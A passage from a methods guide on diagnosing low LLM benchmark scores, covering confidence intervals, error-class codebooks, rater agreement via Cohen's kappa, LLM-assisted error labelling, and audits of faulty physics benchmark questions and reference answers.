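Questions that every model fails need to be read separately, because step 2 removes them. Land and Bikel inspected all 27 questions that every text-generating model failed, and judged that 22 were mislabelled and five were subjective. Most came from one benchmark, where many of the supposedly better responses were a single sentence that did not do what the prompt asked.

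### How certain a share is

A share based on a sample has a margin of error. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If a class makes up a share p of n answers, its 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For the 35 evaluation errors among the 80 PeerQA answers, this gives an interval of about 33% to 55%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), can give misleading results for small samples. For example, it gives an interval of zero width if a class has no cases. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also perform poorly.

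When a sample contains no cases of a class, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the class's true share. If the true share is q, the chance of finding no cases in n answers is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so higher shares are unlikely. In the medical audit, the auditor sampled 60 of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models had solved and found no faulty references. The upper limit is 3/60, or 5%, so about 70 of the 1,448 questions could still have faulty references, which is more than the 65 found among the unanimous failures.

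| Answers read | Interval if the class makes up 10% | Width | Interval if the class makes up 50% | Width | Upper limit if there are no cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 17 points | 36.6% to 63.4% | 27 points | 6% |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 12 points | 40.4% to 59.6% | 19 points | 3% |
| 200 | 6.6% to 14.9% | 8 points | 43.1% to 56.9% | 14 points | 1.5% |
| 400 | 7.4% to 13.3% | 6 points | 45.1% to 54.9% | 10 points | 0.75% |

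Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many answers. Fifty answers are enough to show that an error class is common, but not to rank two classes whose shares are 10% and 15%.

These intervals cover only sampling error and assume that the labels are right and the answers are a random draw from the group of interest. If a second reader moved five of the 35 PeerQA evaluation errors to another class, the share would drop by six points, which the interval does not account for. The 80 answers were also not a random draw, so the interval applies only to similar tails from other questions of the same kind.

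### What to count

A grading error applies to one answer, because the grader may accept the same content in different words, whereas a wrong reference affects every answer to the question. If a model fails a question four times because of a wrong reference, four answers are affected but only one reference needs correcting. Evaluators can count answers to measure how much a fault lowers the score, and count questions to find how many references need correcting.

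Some answers have several parts. If a question asks when and why a bridge closed, a model may get the date right and the reason wrong. Labelling each part separately avoids forcing one class onto the whole answer, but the parts then need a total separate from the total for answers, and long answers contribute more parts than short ones.

*Humanity's First Exam* reports percentages with different denominators, so readers cannot compare them directly. Its share of visual perception errors is a percentage of wrong attempts. Its 40% figure for near misses is a percentage of question-model pairs, so a model that fails the same question repeatedly is counted once for that question.

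Repeated attempts at one question share the same wording, reference and evidence, so they are not independent. A fault in any of these will usually affect every attempt. If each question has m attempts and the correlation between their labels is ρ, then n answers carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With four attempts at each of 20 questions and a correlation of 0.8, the 80 answers are equivalent to about 24 independent ones. The interval for a share of 43.75% would then run from about 26% to 63%.

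Similar questions can be dependent too. *VeRA* (2026) describes a program that generates new variants of mathematics problems. Experts found no errors in 209 variants, which gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the error rate if the variants are independent. But the variants belonged to 149 families, and those in the same family shared a program for computing the answer, so one bug could affect them all. Counting each family once raises the limit to 2.0%.

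Evaluators who compute intervals by resampling can deal with this by drawing whole questions with all their answers, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did. If evaluators only have time to read 80 answers, reading one answer to each of 80 questions will usually give a more precise breakdown than reading four answers to each of 20.

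## Defining the error classes and checking that raters agree

The shares in an error breakdown depend on how raters understand the classes. In PeerQA, for example, the correct answer about the detector head could count as an evaluation error or as partly correct, depending on how much detail a correct answer needs. Evaluators can settle such questions in advance with a codebook that defines each class, gives examples, and lists the order in which raters should consider the classes. Two raters then apply the codebook separately to the same answers, so the evaluators can measure how often the raters agree.

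### How a codebook is made

To define error classes, readers first go through a sample of answers and write down what is wrong with each one, without using predefined classes. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) began this way in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. In the first of their two phases, two scientists asked 68 questions about papers they had written. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model small enough to run on local machines, answered using passages that a retriever had picked. The scientists commented on each answer, then worked with a language-model developer to condense the comments into short notes, such as "hallucinated page numbers" and "missed main point".

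This produced 49 different notes. Of these, 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 only from the scientists, and 14 only from the developer. When the model described tests of a microphone array, the developer noted that details were missing, while the scientist also noticed a mistake about their order. At least one reader should therefore know the subject.

The research team then sorted the notes into seven categories over three two-hour meetings: incorrect answers, invented content, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures. They dropped the notes that called an answer "misleading" because almost any error can mislead a reader, and a class should describe what went wrong rather than its effect.

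Each class then needs a definition, an example and rulings on borderline cases. In the schema, a timeline that leaves out an event counts as incomplete, but one with events in the wrong order counts as a failure to combine information. The team also ruled that a model makes no error if it picks one of two reasonable readings of a question. The table shows an invented entry of this kind for the footbridge question, whose reference answer is "corroded cables and a cracked tower".

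| Part of the entry | Partly correct answer |
|---|---|
| Definition | Everything in the answer is correct, but it lacks something that the reference contains. |
| Clear example | "Corroded cables" |
| Outside the class | "Corroded cables and flood damage", because the flood is a false addition |
| Boundary case | "Structural damage" is true but names neither fault. Ruling: an answer must name at least one of the two faults to belong here. |
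| Also record | Whether the question asked for the missing detail |

In the second phase, ten other scientists each wrote twelve questions about their own papers. They first commented freely on the model's answers, then went through a list of 34 questions based on the schema. All ten had noticed before using the list that the model misinterpreted a paper, and the list turned up no further cases. But only one had noticed invented citation details. According to the results table, eight more found them with the list, although the text names only five. A checklist seems to help most with errors that readers do not think to look for. It could also prompt people to report trivial or nonexistent faults, and the counts alone are not enough to tell whether that happened here.

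The team also found new kinds of error in the scientists' comments, such as invented equations, and added them to the schema. All seven categories appeared again in the free comments, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues take as a sign that expert feedback is consistent. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same team sorted the new comments and used its existing codes wherever they fitted. The second phase also could not test whether two people would apply the schema in the same way, because each scientist judged answers about their own papers and no two of the ten labelled the same answer.

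The scientists found the 34 questions tiring, which is a reason to keep a codebook short. The team left system failures, including failed retrieval, off the list because spotting them requires knowing how the system works. Raters who have to separate missing evidence from faulty reasoning therefore need to see the passages the model received.

Raters also need an "unclear" option, because a forced choice hides their doubts. But they may not use it. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had native speakers of eleven languages judge models' mistakes in two rounds. Nobody chose "Not sure" in the first round's 179 judgements, but different reviewers marked 21 of 142 answers "Unclear" in the second. Beesetty could not tell whether the reviewers or the instructions caused the difference. Evaluators should report the unclear cases as a separate share.

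The last step before the main labelling is a pilot, in which two raters label a small batch of answers separately, compare their labels and rewrite the definitions that caused disagreements. They should then measure their agreement on new answers, because after the discussion their labels for the first batch are no longer independent. If a definition changes later, the raters have to recheck the answers they labelled under the old one.

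### One label or several

A breakdown that adds up to 100% needs exactly one label per answer, but many answers fit more than one class. A common solution is to test for the classes in a fixed order and assign the first that fits. Beesetty found that the order can decide the result.

The study began as an attempt to measure compositional collapse, Beesetty's name for a reasoning mistake in which a model identifies a necessary part of a problem, then drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted mathematical word problems in eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable records, including 1,546 failures. One of the twelve, Claude Sonnet 5, also served as the inspector. It checked every record, including 195 of its own answers, for evidence of three kinds of mistake: collapse; drift, in which the early steps are correct but a later step introduces an error that spreads; and a broken output format.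 Failures without evidence of any of these went into a residual class.

Collapse and drift overlap because a model that identifies a quantity and later leaves it out has often also made correct early steps followed by an error. The inspector found evidence of more than one class in 775 of the 1,546 failures (50.1%), and 761 of these showed collapse and drift but no other class. Beesetty's script originally tested for collapse first, and collapse was the most common mistake in all twelve models. When the script tested for drift first, drift was the most common in eleven of them.

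The residual class always comes last, so the other three tests can be applied in six possible orders. Across these orders, collapse's share ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% and drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%. Collapse was the largest class in three of the orders, and drift was the largest in the other three.

A class receives every failure with any evidence of it when it comes first in the order, and only the failures with no evidence of the others when it comes last. The two ends of the range are therefore the share of failures with some evidence of collapse (76.4%) and the share with evidence of collapse alone (26.4%). These two figures do not depend on the order, and together they are much more informative than any single share between them.

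When several labels fit an answer, evaluators can apply all of them. The classes' shares then add up to more than 100%, and readers can see how much they overlap. But multiple labels do not identify a single cause for each low score, which evaluators need to work out how much of the lost score came from the grader and how much from the model.

For sorting low scores by fault, an order is easier to justify, because some tests depend on the results of others. A rater cannot decide whether the grader rejected a correct answer without knowing what the correct answer is. One workable order is:

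1. Question and reference. Before looking at the model's answer, decide whether the question has a clear answer and whether the reference gives it. If not, label a benchmark error and write down the correct answer, if there is one.
2. Grade. Compare the model's answer with the reference, or with the corrected one. If the answer is correct but scored low, label an evaluation error. If it is right as far as it goes but lacks something, label it partly correct.
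3. Evidence. If the answer is wrong, decide whether a careful reader could have reached the right one from the supplied text. If not, label insufficient context.
4. Reasoning. If the text was sufficient and the answer is still wrong, label a reasoning error.

The rater can answer "unclear" at any step. The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues followed the same principle with three classes: grader, benchmark and model.

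Raters should apply every test, even after one fits. Suppose the footbridge question has the wrong reference answer, "flood damage", the supplied paragraph omits the cause, which is in the missing section 2, and the model answers "an earthquake". The benchmark has an error and the context is insufficient, but the model's answer is also wrong. If the rater records only the benchmark error, someone who later corrects the score may assume that the model was right. Recording every result prevents this, and evaluators can still use the order of the tests to derive a single label when they need one.

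### Measuring agreement with kappa

Two raters who assign labels at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before.

In Beesetty's first human round, one native speaker per language read each of the 179 sampled transcripts. They judged the final answer wrong in 142 of them, and for those they also said whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. The instructions described collapse without using the term. The table compares their judgements with the inspector's.

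| | Human: collapse | Human: not collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector: collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Inspector: not collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Observed agreement. The raters agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 answers, so pₒ = 0.507.
2. Chance agreement. The inspector chose "collapse" for 94/142 of the answers and the humans for 52/142. Random labels at these rates would both be "collapse" with a probability of 94/142 × 52/142 = 0.242, and both "not collapse" with a probability of 48/142 × 90/142 = 0.214. The sum is pₑ = 0.457.
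3. Kappa. κ = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

The inspector and the humans agreed on collapse barely more often than expected by chance. They agreed on whether the final answer was correct for 97.8% of the transcripts (κ = 0.932).

The inspector found collapse in 66% of the answers and the humans found it in 37%. This difference limits how high κ can go, but it does not explain a value this low. At the same overall rates, κ would have been 0.46 if the inspector had flagged all 52 of the humans' cases and 42 others.

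Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high, if a class is rare. If two raters each assign a class to 5 of 100 answers, but have only one of these in common, they agree on 92 answers. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so κ is only 0.16. The 92% agreement comes mostly from answers to which neither rater assigned the class, and the low κ reflects their poor agreement on when to use it. Publishing the full table of counts lets readers see where the raters agreed and disagreed. With more than two classes, evaluators should also calculate κ for each class against all the others, since good agreement on an easy and common class can hide poor agreement on a difficult one.

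### Tracing the disagreement to the instructions

A low κ may mean that the class is too vague to apply consistently, or that one rater is applying it in an unusual way. To find out which, Beesetty recruited a second native speaker for each language, who judged the 142 answers without seeing the earlier labels.

The two humans agreed on 83.5% of the 121 answers to which both gave a definite label (κ = 0.659, 95% interval 0.514 to 0.785), so people could apply the class fairly consistently. The result depends somewhat on how the 21 unclear answers are counted. κ is 0.650 if they all count as "not collapse" and 0.467 if they all count as "collapse".

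Beesetty also had other language models label the same answers. The table shows some of the resulting pairs.

| Raters | Answers | κ for collapse |
|---|---|---|
| First human and second human | 121 | 0.659 |
| Inspector and first human | 121 | 0.074 |
| Inspector and second human | 121 | 0.094 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and inspector | 121 | 0.333 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and second human | 121 | 0.090 |
| Inspector's model with the human instructions, and second human | 106 | 0.636 |
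| Inspector's model with the human instructions, and original inspector | 106 | 0.197 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given the same prompt as the inspector and agreed much more closely with it than with either human. Checking the inspector's labels against another model's rather than humans' would therefore have overstated the inspector's reliability.

The last two rows come from an experiment in which Beesetty reran Claude Sonnet 5 with the exact instructions the humans had received. On the same 106 answers, its κ with the second human rose from 0.147 with the original prompt to 0.636. The original prompt therefore caused most of the gap between the model's κ and the two humans' 0.659. This comparison slightly favors the model because it leaves out 15 answers that the model marked as unclear, which were probably harder.

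The two sets of instructions differed in four ways:

- The inspector's definition covered parts of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the humans' definition covered only parts it had noticed.
- The inspector searched every transcript for evidence of every class, while the humans answered one yes-or-no question, and only about answers they had judged wrong.
- The humans had an example of collapse, and the inspector did not.
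- The prompt told the inspector to judge against the reference answer.

Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. But it does show that small differences in wording can change what a class means even when its name stays the same. Evaluators should publish the full instructions with the results.

The direction of disagreements matters as well as their number. The two humans disagreed on 20 answers, about one in six, but the disagreements nearly balanced. Only the first human saw collapse in nine of them, and only the second did in the other eleven. The overall shares of answers they labeled as collapse were therefore close, at 40.5% and 42.1%. The inspector and the first human disagreed 56 times in one direction and 14 in the other, so their shares were far apart. Raters with a modest κ can still produce a usable percentage if their disagreements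 balance, but their labels for individual answers remain uncertain.

### A missing clause that looked like bad reasoning

Across the whole human sample, the inspector reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did. Beesetty split this figure by language and found that nearly all of the gap came from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. Telugu and Bengali appeared in only one round of the test, and that round consisted of two very similar problems. The inspector reported collapse 4.18 times as often as the native speakers in that round, but only 1.17 times as often in the others.

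The two problems ask what percentage of some puppies have spots. In the English version, Ibrahim's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", for a total of 702. The reference answer counts all 702 as spotted, which gives 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese versions mention the 13 puppies but not the spots, so a reader has no reason to count Ibrahim's puppies as spotted and gets 99 out of 900, or 11%.

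All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages. Many of them reasoned correctly from the text they received and reached 11%. The human sample included 32 of these Bengali and Chinese answers. The inspector labelled 27 of them as collapse, while the human reviewers labelled four as collapse in the first round and eight in the second. One reviewer in the second round noted, without being asked, that the model had counted no spots among Ibrahim's puppies because the question did not mention any.

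The inspector reported this benchmark error as a reasoning failure. Its prompt instructed it to treat the reference as the correct answer and included no class for a question that did not match its reference. A rater who first checked the question against the reference, following the order above, might have caught the mistake before judging the model. A question on which every model scores zero is also worth reading, as in the audits described in the previous section.

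Beesetty's automatic check compared the numbers in all translations of each problem. It found defects such as a Chinese version in which every apartment was vacant instead of eight in each of five complexes, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. But it missed the deletion of "with spots" from the Bengali and Chinese versions because those words contain no number.

The bad translations do not explain the entire gap in that round. In the languages with intact text, the inspector found collapse in 76% of the answers and the humans found it in 28%. But 21 of those 25 answers were in Telugu, and Beesetty was the first-round reviewer for Telugu, so the remaining gap is weak evidence about the inspector.

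### Four checks, and how far the study reaches

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates between models:

1. Change the order of the tests. If the largest class changes, report figures that do not depend on the order.
2. Report how often an answer fits more than one class.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the difficult cases. An early sample from six languages seemed reassuring, with collapse at 62.1% for the inspector and 58.6% for the humans, because the first reviews to come back were for languages in which the models did best. Even then, κ was only 0.280.
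4. If the disagreements lean in one direction, find the answers responsible before reporting a rate.

The third check works much better with two people per answer. With only one, Beesetty would have concluded that the class itself was unusable.

The result about test order is the most reliable in the study. It covers all 1,546 failures and follows from the inspector's output, whether or not the inspector's labels are right. It applies to any single-label scheme with overlapping classes, although the size of the effect will vary with how much the classes overlap.

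The findings about human agreement have a narrower base, since they cover only one class that Beesetty invented, one inspector and eight underlying school-level problems. Each language had one reviewer per round, so the effect of a strict reviewer can't be distinguished from that of an unusual language. The sample was balanced by the inspector's own labels, so its rates do not describe all the failures. Both groups of reviewers saw the same example of collapse and may have agreed partly because it gave them the same narrow idea of the class. The study also did not test whether disagreement about individual answers would change the ranking of models by their rate of collapse, which would require many more labels per model.

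### Letting a language model assign the classes

Reading thousands of answers by hand is rarely practical, so some researchers use language models to write notes on the answers, define the error classes and assign the labels. Some report much stronger checks on these labels than others.

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, present a method for classifying errors, ErrorMap, and the set of classes they made with it, ErrorAtlas. In ErrorMap, a language model receives a failed answer, the question, the reference if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer requires, checks the failed answer against each requirement, and gives the first major error a short name. The model then groups these names into classes and assigns each error to one of them. The team applied ErrorMap to about 7,000 failures by 83 models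 on 35 datasets and obtained 17 main classes. The largest, "missing required element", contains about 16% of the errors.

In one published ErrorMap example, a user asked what Tasmar contains. GPT-4o answered that Tasmar is a brand name for tolcapone, a drug for Parkinson's disease, and described its use and risks. The reference lists tolcapone and 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc. ErrorMap recorded the error as omitting a required ingredient list. A rater could just as well call the answer partly correct, since it names the active ingredient and the question does not clearly ask for the rest. None of ErrorMap's 17 classes covers a faulty reference or a grader's mistake. The diagnosing model can leave the diagnosis empty if it finds no error, which should remove some false rejections, but the published classes do not include a count of them.

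Most of the validation relies on a second language model, which accepted 91% of the individual diagnoses and chose the assigned class over a randomly picked alternative 92% of the time. Neither test is very demanding. In the first, the model was given the proposed diagnosis and only had to approve it. In the second, the random alternative will often be obviously wrong. "Computation error" is easy to tell from "inappropriate refusal", but the difficult decisions are between similar classes, such as "missing required element" and "incomplete reasoning".

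A test with reworded prompts is more informative. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues read 100 pairs of error names that the model had produced for the same failures under different wordings. In 25 pairs, the two names described different errors. Another 30 differed only in how specific they were, and in the remaining 45 one name covered part of the other. Some of the 25 might still have ended up in the same broad class, so 25% is not the error rate of the final labels. But the choice of the "first major error" often depends on how the prompt is worded.

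The team also found that its error shares for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were similar to those from an earlier manual analysis. Similar totals are encouraging but do not show that the individual labels match. In Beesetty's six-language sample, the totals differed by less than four points, but κ was 0.280.

*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that allows several labels per answer. A language model writes a critique of each answer and scores it, by default without a reference. The tool then groups the critiques into recurring issues and links each answer to every issue that applies. In one example, it found no issues in 78.4% of Mixtral 8x7B's answers to GSM8K questions. The shares of the nine listed issues add up to 47.3%, so the other 21.6% of answers had about 2.2 issues each on average. Allowing only one label per answer would have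 discarded more than half of these labels.

Some of the issues overlap so much that a developer would struggle to treat them as separate problems. On a set of technical support questions, for example, the two largest issues for Mixtral 8x7B were "omission of necessary details or steps" (36.3%) and "lack of specificity and completeness in responses" (31.2%).

The validation was a survey of twelve practitioners who tried the tool. On average, they rated its ability to reveal issues they would have missed at 4.33 but its trustworthiness at 3.83, and some found the descriptions vague. The ratings show that people found the tool useful, but they don't measure whether the critiques were right or whether a person would have assigned the same issues.

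Pham, Le and Luu (2026) tested their classes more thoroughly in *GRACE*, a benchmark for finding steps in a model's reasoning that the supplied text does not support. The language model Qwen3.5-27B wrote free-form critiques of more than 30,000 such steps. Software grouped the critiques into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight classes, four for factual errors and four for inference errors.

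To check whether the classes depended on which model wrote the critiques, the team had a second model, Gemma-4-31B, critique the same steps, then assigned each critique to the nearest existing cluster. The shares of the four factual classes changed by no more than about three percentage points. The table shows the other four classes.

| Class of inference error | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
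| Rule violation | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Reversed reasoning, such as swapping cause and effect | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Overreaching claim | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| Wrong reading of the argument | 21.7% | 25.7% |

When the critic changed, reversed reasoning's share of the errors fell by almost half. Pham and colleagues write that the ranking stayed the same, but in their figures this class falls from second place to last and overreaching claims rise from third to first. A team using such a breakdown to decide what to fix would set different priorities depending on the critic.

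This test could not reveal a missing class, because every critique had to go into an existing cluster. The team therefore repeated the whole process with Gemma-4-31B and arrived at the same eight classes. But people again did the final merging, and some of their choices are debatable. For example, they put a cluster of false claims that the text lacked some information under "wrong reading of the argument", although one of the factual classes covers such claims. The list of classes seems fairly stable, but their boundaries and shares seem much less so.

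GRACE also has the strongest human check of the three projects. Two pairs of trained annotators labelled 2,044 steps, with the members of each pair working independently, and a fifth person settled disagreements. Agreement within pairs (κ) was 0.82 on whether the text supported a step and 0.75 on the class of error. This was not an easy sample, because the steps came from cases on which language models had disagreed.

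The best language model tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro, reached an F1 score of 81 out of 100 for finding unsupported steps and 72 for naming the class of error. Definitions also helped with detection. Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 with the list of classes and 68.8 without it, and the scientists similarly found more invented citations with a checklist. With current tools, evaluators can use a model to propose labels for a large set of answers. Before publishing the share of errors in each class, however, they should have two people independently label a random sample of the answers and compare the model's labels with theirs for each class.

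## Testing the question and the reference answer

The first test of a low score is whether the question has a clear answer and the reference gives it. Raters can check this in five steps:

1. Solve the question from its text alone, without looking at the reference or the model's answer.
2. Write down every assumption the solution needed, and look for other readings of the question that would give a different answer.
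3. Compare the solution with the reference. If they differ, find the step where they diverge, or look up the fact in a published source.
4. Have a second expert repeat the check without seeing the first one's verdict.
5. Repair the question or the reference, exclude the question, or keep it as it is.

Experts who read the reference solution first may follow its reasoning and miss a mistake in it. Ansari and colleagues therefore asked reviewers for two of the six benchmarks in their physics audit to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. The students who checked the other four benchmarks saw an AI-written preliminary review along with each question, which may have steered them towards its verdict. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had engineers judge each task themselves before using notes from an automated screening tool.

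Some errors in reference answers take seconds to find. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions from many fields, asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where the angles separate pairs of stars. The reference answer is −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and the reference answer must be wrong. The question's author had the right formula but made a mistake in the final arithmetic, which should give 2 − √2.

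A question can also clearly lack the information needed to answer it. One in PRISM-Physics, a set of advanced physics problems, asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives no distance or speed. The choices are 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, and the reference answer is 33. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered that the information was insufficient.

Other cases depend on what the question's author meant. UGPhysics asks whether a weight on a spring can ever return to its resting position sooner if the friction is below a certain critical value. The reference answer is no, probably because critical friction makes the weight settle fastest without overshooting. But the question does not mention overshooting, and without that condition the answer is yes. An auditor could change the reference to "yes" or add the missing condition to the question.

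### Repair, exclude or keep

The best repairs add only what a solver needs to reach a unique answer. One question in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet whose spins sit on a honeycomb grid. It asks how many lowest-energy states a small version of the magnet has, how many belong to a particular class, and what their energy is to three decimal places. The question sets the coupling strengths to 1 but omits the energy formula.

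Physicists write this formula either with Pauli matrices, σ, or with spin operators, S = σ/2. Each term multiplies two of them, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The auditor added the formula

H = −Σσᵢˣσⱼˣ − Σσᵢʸσⱼʸ − Σσᵢᶻσⱼᶻ,

where each sum runs over the links in one of the grid's three directions. The solver still has to do all the same physics. Rescaling the energy does not change the number of states, so this ambiguity affected only the last part of the question.

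Repairing a question keeps its subject in the benchmark and lets evaluators compare scores on the same set of questions. If only the reference changes, evaluators can regrade the old answers, but if the wording changes, the models have to answer again. The main risks are that an added condition gives away part of the solution or that the repair introduces a new fault. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) used language models to check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules from education research. MMLU-Pro had added model-written answer choices to make an older benchmark harder, and *BenchMarker* found that some of these choices were implausible and that others were correct, leaving those questions with more than one right answer. The checker agreed only moderately with people (κ of about 0.5 for the best models), but the finding is a good reason to put every repaired question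 through the first four steps again.

Exclusion is quicker and suits a question that no small addition can fix. It also changes what the benchmark measures, and if evaluators examined only failures, it can only raise the score. They should therefore also report the original score on only the remaining questions.

Evaluators can reasonably keep a question when experts cannot settle whether it is faulty, since a reviewer from a neighbouring field may know less about it than its author. They can label such questions and report scores with and without them. Keeping a question known to be faulty mainly helps comparison with older results, but it leaves the error in the score.

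### Six physics benchmarks

Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team, wanted to know why physicists reported good experiences with models that scored poorly on physics benchmarks. They chose three benchmarks based on existing exercises and exams (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics) and three that experts had written from scratch (CritPt, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory). Reviewers worked in their own subfields and gave each case one of the three labels in the table. If the question or reference answer was faulty, "benchmark error" took precedence over the other labels.

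| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202, failed on up to five attempts | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 of 100, failed on five attempts | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100, failed on one attempt | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 of 100, failed on one attempt | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 56 of 70, whatever the model answered | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
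| CMT-Benchmark | All 50, whatever the model answered | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| Total | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Of these 308 cases, the paper's headline total, 63% are benchmark errors, 31% are grader errors and 6% are model errors. According to the appendix, the pooled figure leaves out CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, but the table of counts includes them. Without these two benchmarks, the total is 250 cases, of which 143 (57%) are benchmark errors, 95 (38%) are grader errors and 12 (5%) are model errors.

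The smaller total is better to quote because it includes only rejected answers. In CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, a faulty question counted even if the model's answer had been accepted, and grader errors could not be counted because no verdicts on individual questions were available. The share of model errors is almost the same in both totals.

The 5% share is low partly because of how the team chose the cases. A model that gets a question wrong one time in three by chance will fail all five independent attempts only about 0.4% of the time, so the reviewers of HLE-Physics and PHYBench saw few occasional slips and mostly persistent failures. The share would probably be higher among all wrong attempts.

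Two physics PhD students reviewed each of 196 cases, and one reviewed each of the other 54. The two reviewers chose the same label for 140 of these 196 cases (71%). κ was about 0.46, assuming reviewers used each label about as often as it appears in the final counts. A third reviewer settled the 56 disagreements. In 34 of them, the first two disagreed about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, one of the two had blamed the model.

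Thirteen of the disputes between benchmark and model error were in HLE-Physics, where only eight of the 98 cases were finally classified as model errors. If the third reviewer had blamed the model in every dispute, there would have been at most 21. Model errors would still have been a minority, but the team would have excluded fewer questions.

### How much of the rise came from exclusion

After the audit, the team scored the models again on the remaining questions. The auditors repaired faulty questions in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark where they could, and excluded faulty questions from the other four benchmarks. A language-model judge graded all the new answers using the same instructions. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy over four attempts per question, except for the original CritPt score, which averages five.

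| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Highest score from dropping questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% of 202 | 78.7% of 116 | 82.3% |
| PHYBench | 26.5% of 100 | 90.2% of 87 | 30.5% |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% of 100 | 94.6% of 74 | 17.6% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% of 100 | 92.1% of 82 | 100% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% of 50 | 87.2% of 49 | 62.2% |
| CritPt | 32.3% of 70 | 87.5% of 54 | 41.9% |

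The last column shows what the score would be if every correct answer had been to a question that stayed in the benchmark. For HLE-Physics, 47.3% of 202 questions is about 95.5 correct answers. Dividing that by the 116 remaining questions gives 82.3%, which is higher than the corrected score, so dropping 86 questions could account for the entire rise without better answers or grading. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, exclusion explains very little of the increase, and most of it must come from the new grader.

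The 82.3% is an upper limit, because the runs that selected questions for review were separate from the runs behind the original scores. In the original runs, the model may have succeeded on some questions that it failed in the selection runs and that the auditors then excluded. This did happen on UGPhysics, where the model originally had at least one accepted answer on 85 questions, but only 82 remained after the audit. The original score on the 116 remaining HLE-Physics questions would show whether it also happened there, but the published results do not include that score.

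The model was also likely to do well on the remaining questions. In the selection run, GPT-5.6-Sol had given an accepted answer to 104 of the 116, or 90%. Its corrected share of questions solved at least once in four attempts is 91%. Nobody reviewed the 104 for faulty reference answers.

Ansari and colleagues reply that the excluded questions are not simply ones the model cannot answer, because in many cases its solution was correct and the reference was wrong. The question about the four stars is an example. They do not report how many of the 86 were like this. The corrected score is equivalent to about 91 correct answers. If experts had repaired all 86 excluded questions, the model's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 45%, if it solved none of them, to 88%, if it solved them all. The 78.7% therefore applies only to the questions that survived the audit, and the 31-point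 rise does not measure how much faulty questions had lowered the original score.

Excluding questions chosen from one model's failures can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 were almost level on HLE-Physics at first, at 47.3% and 47.0%. After the exclusions, GPT-5.6-Sol led by 78.7% to 75.7%. A three-point gap on 116 questions may be chance, but removing questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed is likely to help that model most.

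### Repairing the questions

CMT-Benchmark gives stronger evidence that faulty materials had lowered scores. Reviewers checked all 50 questions, found faults in 30, repaired 29 and excluded one. The grader stayed the same, so the score's rise from 61.0% to 87.2% came almost entirely from the repairs, apart from variation between runs.

The repairs may also have made the questions easier, but this is harder to determine. One question asks which of four statements about the quantum Ising model, a simple model of interacting spins, are correct. The reference was (a) and (c), and GPT-5.6-Sol chose (a) and (b). According to the auditor's notes, the reference should have included (b), and (c) was false as written. The model's answer was arguably right, at least for a one-dimensional chain, so changing only the reference might have been enough. Instead, the auditor specified the one-dimensional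 case and reworded (b) and (c) to make them true, which changed the reference to (a), (b) and (c). GPT-5.6-Sol gave that answer to the revised question.

Each question in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt had one expert reviewer. The project team looked over the submissions, but no second specialist solved the questions independently. Reviewers could use AI tools if they verified the results themselves.

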